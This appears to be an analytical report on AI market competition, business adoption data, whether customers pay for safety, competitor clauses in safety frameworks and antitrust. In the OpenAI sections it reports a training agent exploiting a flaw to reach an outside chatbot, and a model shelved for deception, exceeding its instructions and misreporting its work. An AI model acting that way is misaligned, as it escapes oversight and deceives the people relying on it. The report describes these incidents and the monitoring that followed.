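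### What Ramp counts

Ramp provides company cards and pays invoices for American businesses. It counts a business as a provider's customer in any month the business pays that provider. The payment can be for API tokens or for subscriptions to an app such as ChatGPT, so the figures include many companies that never use an API.

In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) puts Ramp's sample at more than 85,000 businesses. Benaich points out that a payment doesn't prove anyone used the product, and that Ramp can miss free tools and purchases made outside its system. Ramp probably undercounts Google, because many companies get Gemini with their office software. It may also miss Claude when a company buys it through Amazon's cloud, since Amazon sends the bill.

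Ramp's customers are much more likely to use AI than American businesses in general. In early May 2026, about half of them were paying for AI, while a nationally representative Census Bureau survey found that 19.8% of firms were using it. The difference between paying for AI and using it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that 80% of venture-backed companies paid for AI in March, compared with 45% of companies with neither venture capital nor private equity backing. Anthropic was already ahead of OpenAI among the venture-backed companies, by 66% to 59%.

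The table shows the share of all businesses in the sample that paid each company:

| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| March | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Part of this rise may be an artefact of changes in Ramp's sample. Ramp's monthly changes imply that Anthropic was at 41.0% in May and OpenAI at 39.6%, so both would have gained about seven points in a single month, right after OpenAI had lost almost three. Benaich warns that a change in the sample can move the percentages even when businesses behave much as before. The sample seems to have grown, because VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) put it at more than 50,000 businesses in May.

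The cause of the jump is unclear, so the gap between the two companies is more reliable than either company's level. OpenAI led by 16.4 points in January, and Anthropic led by 2.1 in April and 4.2 in October. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses the same data, also ranks Anthropic first among the providers Ramp tracks.

Anthropic's business adoption grew fastest when customers had good reasons to hesitate. It rose about six points in March, when the company received formal notice of the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Ramp concluded that businesses had "shrugged it off", although some government contractors plainly had not. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Claude also had frequent outages and usage limits that spring, and that users complained its answers had got worse. Adoption still rose by 3.8 points in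 April.

### Low churn and high overlap

Anthropic and OpenAI each lost about 4% of their business customers in January, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Anthropic's cancellation rate should have been higher than OpenAI's if its rules were driving many customers away, and lower if trust was keeping them. The two effects could have offset each other, but the equal rates, which predate Fable 5, don't give much support to either explanation.

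If a supplier kept losing 4% of its business customers each month, about 61% would remain after a year (0.96^12). Those customers aren't especially loyal, but they stay at a higher rate than consumers do. Using card records covering 174 million people, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI* that major AI services kept only 20–45% of their paying subscribers for a year, and that consumers switched more around the release of major models.

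OpenAI's churn probably rose after January, when it was 4%. The share of businesses paying OpenAI fell from 35.2% in March to 32.3% in April. Unless the sample changed, at least 8% of its customers stopped paying that month.

In January, about 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, and 16% of all businesses paid both, up from 8% a year earlier. Ramp inferred that companies were adding Anthropic alongside OpenAI rather than replacing one with the other. But in May, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. These findings are hard to reconcile unless "switched" includes companies that moved only some of their work, or much of the switching happened after January.

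The May report also says that 52% of businesses paying either company were paying both. If that applies to April, about 23% of all businesses paid both companies and about 12% paid Anthropic but not OpenAI, up from about 3.5% in January. The number that used both was also growing quickly.

High overlap and low churn could mean that customers are loyal or that most of their work has gone elsewhere. Suppose 100 companies each spend $10,000 a month with Anthropic. In one case, they all prefer Claude and buy a few ChatGPT subscriptions for curious staff. In the other, Claude keeps refusing their requests, and each company moves $9,000 of its monthly work to OpenAI. Ramp's customer counts would show no churn and 100% overlap in both cases, but Anthropic would earn $1,000,000 a month in the first and $100,000 in the second. If the companies moved only their refused requests, as in the earlier example,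 Anthropic's revenue would hardly change either.

Spending figures can show shifts that customer counts miss. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share of businesses rose by 1.1 percentage points in October while OpenAI's stayed flat. Yet businesses increased their spending on OpenAI's tokens by 2.1% and on Anthropic's by only 0.5%. Customer counts and revenue can diverge like this because 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that the two companies get from Ramp's customers. A provider would therefore lose far more revenue if a few large companies moved half their work elsewhere than if hundreds of small ones cancelled.

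The research firm Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. On the usual definition, this means that customers from a year earlier now pay about nine times as much in total, counting those who left as paying nothing. The figure rules out a mass departure from Anthropic, but many customers could still have left. If all the customers had spent the same amount and half had left, the rest would need to spend 18 times as much as before to produce the same figure.

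Businesses that want to escape the leading companies' rules can use model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models, including Chinese and open-weight ones. The share of AI-buying businesses that pay for such a platform rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August. Hardly any of these businesses gave up the leading companies. In June, 93.2% of the platforms' business users also paid Anthropic and 85.8% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. Only 3.6% paid neither, or about 0.2% of all businesses that buy AI.

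These users are among the businesses best equipped to leave. The typical one paid $248 per employee for AI in June, compared with less than $11 for the typical AI buyer. They were also more likely than other AI buyers to pay Anthropic. Across the sample, about 79% of businesses that bought any AI in October paid Anthropic. So companies with easy access to laxer models still found Claude worth buying, but Ramp can't see which requests they sent to which model, or which companies run open-weight models on their own machines, as Hugging Face did.

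### Why businesses choose a provider or leave it

Payment records don't include customers' reasons for buying or cancelling. Researchers could survey business buyers, asking them to rank safety against quality, price, security and reliability, and asking those who had cancelled why they did. Without such a survey, researchers have to infer the reasons from the timing of purchases and from what people who follow the market say.

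Price matters to businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* describes businesses that have made cheaper models the default for all their staff because those models do the work well enough. The price businesses actually paid per million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic cut their prices.

Model quality seems to matter at least as much as usage policy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter because users disliked several recent Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, so programming ability probably explains more of Anthropic's success than its usage policy does.

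Reliability protects established suppliers generally, more than strict ones in particular. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that customers often buy a complete service, not just a model, so a supplier's capacity to serve them and their confidence in the contract can keep them from leaving even when a free model is about as good. The Chinese developer Moonshot had to temporarily stop taking new subscribers after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it couldn't meet demand. OpenAI and Google can offer businesses this reliability too.

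Fable's data-retention terms, one of Anthropic's safety measures, put the company at a disadvantage on security and privacy. Mowshowitz lists them among its problems in the third quarter.

Some businesses may also choose a supplier for its principles, as some consumers did when they moved to Claude after OpenAI's military deal. Ramp's May report lists "policy stances," product updates and billing changes among the reasons customers have turned against OpenAI or Anthropic, but it doesn't say how many customers each reason affected. Investors also have some influence. Kharazian thinks venture capital firms use top-down instructions and portfolio-wide deals to spread AI tools among the companies they fund.

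Businesses are adopting SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, despite its reputation for looser rules. It accepted the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI did. Its share of Ramp's businesses rose by 2.2 points in October to 6.3%, the largest gain of any provider. Kharazian credits its coding product, a popular consumer agent and its computing power. Anthropic still has about seven times as many of Ramp's businesses.

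### What users trust and what they pay for

A June 2026 survey asked consumers about trust more directly. It covered 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, weighted to represent all AI users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. Claude had only 7% of overall use but a third of coding tasks. Among people who used both Claude and a competitor, Claude was rated more trustworthy in every pairing.

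This is the best evidence that Anthropic's customers trust it, but people who use Claude have already chosen it, and those who distrusted it may have stopped. Claude also had by far the largest gap between users' and non-users' ratings, so trust in it seems to come more from using the product than from the company's public reputation for safety. If the same is true of businesses, trust is more likely to help Anthropic keep customers than attract them.

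The respondents were not API customers, so they don't negotiate contracts or have to consider what a model might say to their own customers. Still, their choices show which protections people value. In an experiment where they chose between services with different data rules and prices, they were willing to pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep humans from reading their conversations. They cared less about keeping AI models out of them. This suggests that a provider loses less goodwill by using an automatic safety classifier than by having its staff review conversations, the practice that angered AI Dungeon's players.

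### Protecting customers and limiting them

The respondents were willing to pay for their own privacy. Businesses have similar reasons to pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, leaks nothing and doesn't embarrass them, but much less reason to pay for rules that restrict their own work to protect someone else. Anthropic's argument looks stronger than it is because people use the word "safety" for both.

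| Safeguard | Who mainly benefits | What a law-abiding business customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer invented facts | The customer | Fewer errors to correct |
| Ignoring malicious instructions hidden in documents | The customer | Less risk of stolen data |
| Refusing abusive requests from visitors to the customer's website | The customer and its visitors | Less risk of embarrassment |
| Refusing to write exploits | Possible victims of attacks | Nothing, and it may lose some security work |
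| Banning mass surveillance of Americans | People who might be watched | Nothing |
| Keeping prompts for 30 days to detect attacks | Possible victims of attacks | Less privacy |

A bank benefits if criminals can't use Claude to attack it, even if the bank buys all its AI from OpenAI, so it has no reason to pay Anthropic more for that protection. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and markets usually supply too little of it because people can enjoy it without paying.

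Some limits put off some customers and suit others, depending on whether the company paying for the model wants the refused work done. The person typing the requests often works for or is served by that company, and may want different things from it. An employer may be glad that a model won't help an employee forge an invoice, and a school may want a tutor that refuses to write pupils' essays.

Anthropic sells Claude's reliability and its usage restrictions together. A company that values Claude's accuracy and careful handling of data will usually accept a ban on writing exploits, since it would never write them anyway. Revenue from such customers can help make up for the business Anthropic loses through its restrictions. This works only while competitors are less reliable. A rival that matched Claude's reliability without its restrictions would give a bank everything it pays Anthropic for,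 and would also attract a security firm whose requests Claude had refused.

Customer service is a good test of how much businesses will pay for protection, because the public uses its chatbots directly. Customer support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian expects this work to suit cheap, fast models better than the most expensive ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. If that proves right, many businesses will have decided that a cheaper model is safe enough even where bad answers would be most visible.

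### Tsoy's model of who pays for safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes how much safety a market would supply if everyone cared only about profit. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some of its reputation or pays a penalty. In the main version of the analysis, the provider bears none of these losses.

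The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates its fee with the provider, decides whether to do more training with its own data, and finally chooses how much to sell. Tsoy measures safety investment in training examples and gives an agency's cost per unit of output as:

cost = a + b / N^β, where N = k + (n + 1)^ρ

Here a is the cost with perfect safety training, b sets the size of the extra cost that training can reduce, and β determines how quickly that extra cost falls. The provider collects n examples, and the agency adds k of its own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to an agency than examples from its own conversations.

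Suppose a is $0.10 per conversation, b is $0.20, and β and ρ are both one half, so the powers are square roots. The provider has collected 9,999 examples and the agency has none. N is then the square root of 10,000, or 100, and each conversation costs $0.10 + $0.20/10 = $0.12. If the agency adds 300 examples of its own, N rises to 400 and the cost falls to $0.10 + $0.20/20 = $0.11, which saves the agency $10,000 on a million conversations.

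The provider would have to collect another 150,000 general examples to achieve the same reduction, but those examples would help every agency at once. If more than 500 agencies used the model, that would be fewer examples in total than if each agency collected its own 300.

An agency keeps investing in safety until another example would cost more than it saved. If the provider invests more, the agencies invest less, but the combined level of safety never falls. Competition gives the agencies another reason to invest, because one with lower costs can take sales from the others. Tsoy finds that they generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because part of each agency's gain is a loss to the others. Strong competition can also reduce investment by leaving firms with less profit to gain from being safer.

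In Tsoy's model, the provider cares about safety only because it can charge the agencies more for a safer model. Tsoy assumes that the provider and each agency split the gain from their deal according to their bargaining power, taking all other deals as given. The provider therefore pays the whole cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose further training would cost the provider $300,000 and make access worth $50,000 more to each of ten agencies. If we ignore the sales they take from one another, the training is worth $500,000 to them together. But if the provider can capture only 40% of that through flat subscription fees, it earns an extra $200,000, which leaves it with a net loss of $100,000 on the training. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid for the training, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided how much to invest.

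API customers usually pay by the token, which makes the problem worse in Tsoy's model. Charging per token discourages the agencies from using the AI, so the provider earns less than it would from a flat fee and has less reason to invest in safety.

The model partly supports Anthropic's claim. Businesses will pay for safety that reduces their own losses, even when the provider isn't liable for accidents. But a rule that stops an agency from doing lawful, profitable work would make the AI less valuable to it, so the agency would agree to a lower fee. The main version of the model also has only one provider. An agency can refuse to use AI but can't move to a laxer competitor, so the model doesn't show whether a strict provider would keep its customers.

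Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors, which decrease steadily with more training data and increase in proportion to use. An epidemic caused with a model's help wouldn't fit that pattern, because billions of conversations might pass before one happened. Most of the damage would fall on people who had never bought anything from the provider or its customers, and a customer such as a travel agency could lose no more than it owned. Even a perfectly informed agency would therefore pay far less to prevent an epidemic than the epidemic would cost everyone else.

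## Safety standards that depend on what competitors do

Since customers will pay little to protect strangers, limits on dangerous uses depend largely on what providers promise to do regardless of customer demand. The leading AI companies publish these promises as safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities a model might develop and the safeguards it would then need. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made some of their promises depend on what other companies do.

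### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

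The framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and provide information to support its claim that they are.

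Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version of the policy, in which OpenAI says only that it "may adjust our requirements". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains that sentence and gives the conditions in the next one. The conditions appear demanding, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. OpenAI can easily stay safer than a rival with hardly any safeguards, so the condition about overall risk matters most. That condition is easiest to meet when the rival's model is nearly as dangerous as OpenAI's, which is also when a refusal prevents the least harm.

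Competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the clause, because its safety advisers also consider the risk already posed by other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly when that risk affects the result.

Since 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. The version adopted on February 24, 2026 drops the general commitment to pause alone and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still expects to delay development in narrower circumstances, such as when it leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

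Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the highest security requirements alone. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a set of safety goals.

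The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend some safeguards for the whole industry, because these safeguards would do little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. Google says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too.

Customers notice rules on deployment, such as classifiers and identity checks, whenever a request fails, but they notice rules on training only indirectly, when a model arrives late, costs more or is weaker than a competitor's. A deployment rule may lose the provider very little business, because a customer can send only the blocked request elsewhere. With a training rule, the provider could lose its lead in quality, which is a main reason customers tolerate its other rules.

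Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this distinction, since it loosened its rule on training while keeping or tightening its rules on use. Two days after dropping its general commitment to pause, it refused the Pentagon's terms, and in June it launched Fable 5 with unusually strict classifiers.

### Why two providers might both relax

Suppose two providers with similar models each earn $10 million a month under strict rules. If one relaxes its rules alone, it takes $4 million of monthly business from the other. Misuse of its model then costs both providers $3 million each, because the public and regulators blame the whole industry. The table shows monthly earnings, with provider A's first:

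| | B stays strict | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A stays strict | $10 million, $10 million | $3 million, $11 million |
| A relaxes | $11 million, $3 million | $4 million, $4 million |

A earns $1 million more by relaxing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If each considers only its own earnings, both relax and each earns $4 million, although each would have earned $10 million if both had stayed strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

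Relaxing pays when the business a provider gains, or wins back, is worth more than its own share of the damage. Several things can change that comparison:

| Change to the example | Business gained by relaxing | Provider's own cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $3 million | Relax |
| One model is much better, so fewer customers switch over rules | $2 million | $3 million | Stay strict |
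| Courts charge a provider another $2 million for misuse of its model | $4 million | $5 million | Stay strict |
| Relaxing also drives away $2 million of business from customers who want strict rules | $2 million | $3 million | Stay strict |

A strict provider often stands to lose little business, because customers can send just their refused requests elsewhere. But relaxing the rules can also cost a provider little. A newcomer with little reputation to lose, or a developer that gives its model away, may bear much less than $3 million of the damage. It might relax its rules even if the established companies all had good reason to stay strict.

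The example also assumes that each provider chooses once. If they set their rules every month, A could promise to stay strict only as long as B does. If B relaxed its rules, it would earn $11 million in the first month and $4 million in each later month. After two months it would have $15 million, instead of the $20 million it would have earned by staying strict. A competitor clause can discourage a rival from relaxing its rules if the rival wants the same customers and expects retaliation. OpenAI's clause is a weak threat because OpenAI must remain the stricter company even after adjusting its safeguards.

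### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people respond to a rival in this kind of contest. It analysed the choices of 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

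A player's risk of a setback rose with the share of their own choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The setback applied only if the player won or tied.

The two main predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a separate measure of willingness to take risks did not predict people's choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, so their remaining findings are exploratory.

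The clearest finding was that players responded to each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if an opponent had just done so, other things being equal. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the most detailed analyses, the effect of race position was barely significant in one version (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

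Fernández Domingos and Han also built a mathematical model in which successful strategies spread. With strong selection, the best strategy at the lowest risk level was to always choose Unsafe. At the middle level, it was to start with Unsafe and then respond to the opponent, and at the highest level, it was to start with Safe and then respond. Early choices may therefore matter in a new market because other companies react to them.

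The participants were not running AI companies, and the setbacks fell on the players who took the risks. When an AI company relaxes its safeguards, much of the harm may fall on outsiders, which gives the company less reason to be careful. The experiment also had no customers, so it is better evidence about the temptation to speed up training than about whether a provider will loosen its refusals to win back business.

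### OpenAI's stricter rules

OpenAI's conduct in late 2026 is good evidence that competition doesn't always lower standards. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run and began rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Its new monitoring added about 20% to computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its new model, Astra, Critical for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards. Astra was the first model it had put in that category.

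On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

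OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the resulting rules. OpenAI trains its most capable models without internet access and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass a safety review before staff use it for ordinary work, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour, classifiers and investigations of suspicious users.

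Most of the new requirements therefore concern training and internal use. They don't make a released model refuse more requests, although OpenAI says they slow its releases. The extra monitoring may also lead to higher prices or tighter usage limits for customers.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

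Safety is the most direct explanation. The Preparedness Framework lists minimal signs of "deception or scheming" as one possible reason to trust a powerful model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as good at hacking as the previous model, a tendency to go beyond its instructions could have been dangerous.

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, where a programmer may give an agent access to a company's code. An agent that does unauthorised work and misreports it would harm the paying customer first. OpenAI could wait because users already liked its earlier Astra model. Ramp's October figures show no loss of business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

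Legal and political pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. Around the same time, OpenAI apologised for its response to AI breaches of Australian government systems (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*). California can also fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. But there is no public evidence that any law required OpenAI to withhold the model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as seemingly unilateral and argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

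Some evidence casts doubt on whether OpenAI is becoming more cautious. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team remains. Safety was probably the immediate reason OpenAI shelved the model, and having a strong existing product made the decision easier.

The decision shows that a company in a close race can delay a product over safety. It is weaker evidence about rules that customers dislike, because customers also want an agent that follows instructions. OpenAI's cyber safeguards are a better test of such rules. In September, OpenAI could arguably have invoked its competitor clause because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability and weak safeguards, but it strengthened its protections for Astra instead.

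OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively and argued that a company holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards worked. They didn't specify the first limit.

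### Laws and agreements that bind several providers

A shared minimum standard would change the earlier payoff table by preventing either provider from loosening its restrictions alone. Existing minimum standards mostly require companies to manage severe risks or disclose how they do so, and don't list the requests a model must refuse.

| Floor | Misuse safeguards and refusals | Open-weight models | Foreign developers |
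|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Requires developers to reduce systemic risks, which can require misuse safeguards | Covers the most powerful ones | Covers those that offer models in the EU |
| California's frontier AI law | Requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks | No general exemption | Can cover them, but is harder to enforce abroad |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | No general exemption | Similar to California's |
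| White House accord | Requires audited safety controls, which may include misuse safeguards | Covers signatories only | No Chinese signatories |

The EU AI Act has the strongest requirements of the four. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even to open-weight models, which the law exempts from some others. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission would still struggle to control a foreign model that Europeans had already downloaded.

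The main duties in California's law apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Smaller developers of capable open-weight models may fall below the revenue threshold. A company could comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. The law makes it riskier to break a promise, but it doesn't stop a company from making a less demanding one.

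OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the California and EU rules, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. Breaking a voluntary promise in the Preparedness Framework therefore might not break California's law. This weakens the legal explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027, so it could not have forced that decision. It resembles California's law but requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee those developers.

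*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to four layers of safety controls and to audits, but the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

In Gan's mathematical model, each company divides its computing power between serving customers, safety research and building stronger models. A company that moves faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. In the model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on research would lengthen this to 69 months.

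The model also suggests that requiring a minimum share of computing power for safety would not be enough on its own. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while a common limit on research would reduce it to 4.1%. If only one company slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan concludes that the accord's audits could make development safer but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

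These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model concerns training and leaves out revenue from serving customers, so it doesn't show how many customers would leave a provider with strict refusals.

Governments could extend safety rules to more laxly run models by regulating the companies that host them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes security duties for developers, hosting companies, and businesses that offer AI products. Such duties could apply to an American service that hosts a Chinese model. They would be much harder to enforce against someone running the model on their own hardware.

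### Antitrust limits on private agreements

Companies could try to set shared minimum standards themselves. OpenAI has pledged to develop voluntary standards with other leading companies "with or without government support". But competitors that agree to restrict their products may break antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding and defended the ban as necessary for public safety.

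On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Companies may each decide to slow down, even for similar reasons, without breaking the law, so the legal question is whether they agreed to do it together.

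Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. A waiver could help because both providers in the payoff table might stay strict if each could rely on the other's promise. Without legal protection, their lawyers may advise them not to discuss such a promise. The waiver could cover only specified safety measures, not prices or customers.

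The case against a waiver is that the companies could use safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors, and that uniform refusals could help the leading models gain market share. Customers whose lawful work every major provider refused would have fewer providers to choose from. Some cooperation, such as developing shared tests, may already be legal without a waiver. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

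Guidance would help most with activities that leave each company free to make its own decisions, such as sharing test methods and warnings about attacks. A joint promise to refuse certain customers or delay new models carries more legal risk, and guidance alone would not prevent private lawsuits over it. A legislature could impose the same restrictions without any agreement between competitors, including on companies that would never have signed one.
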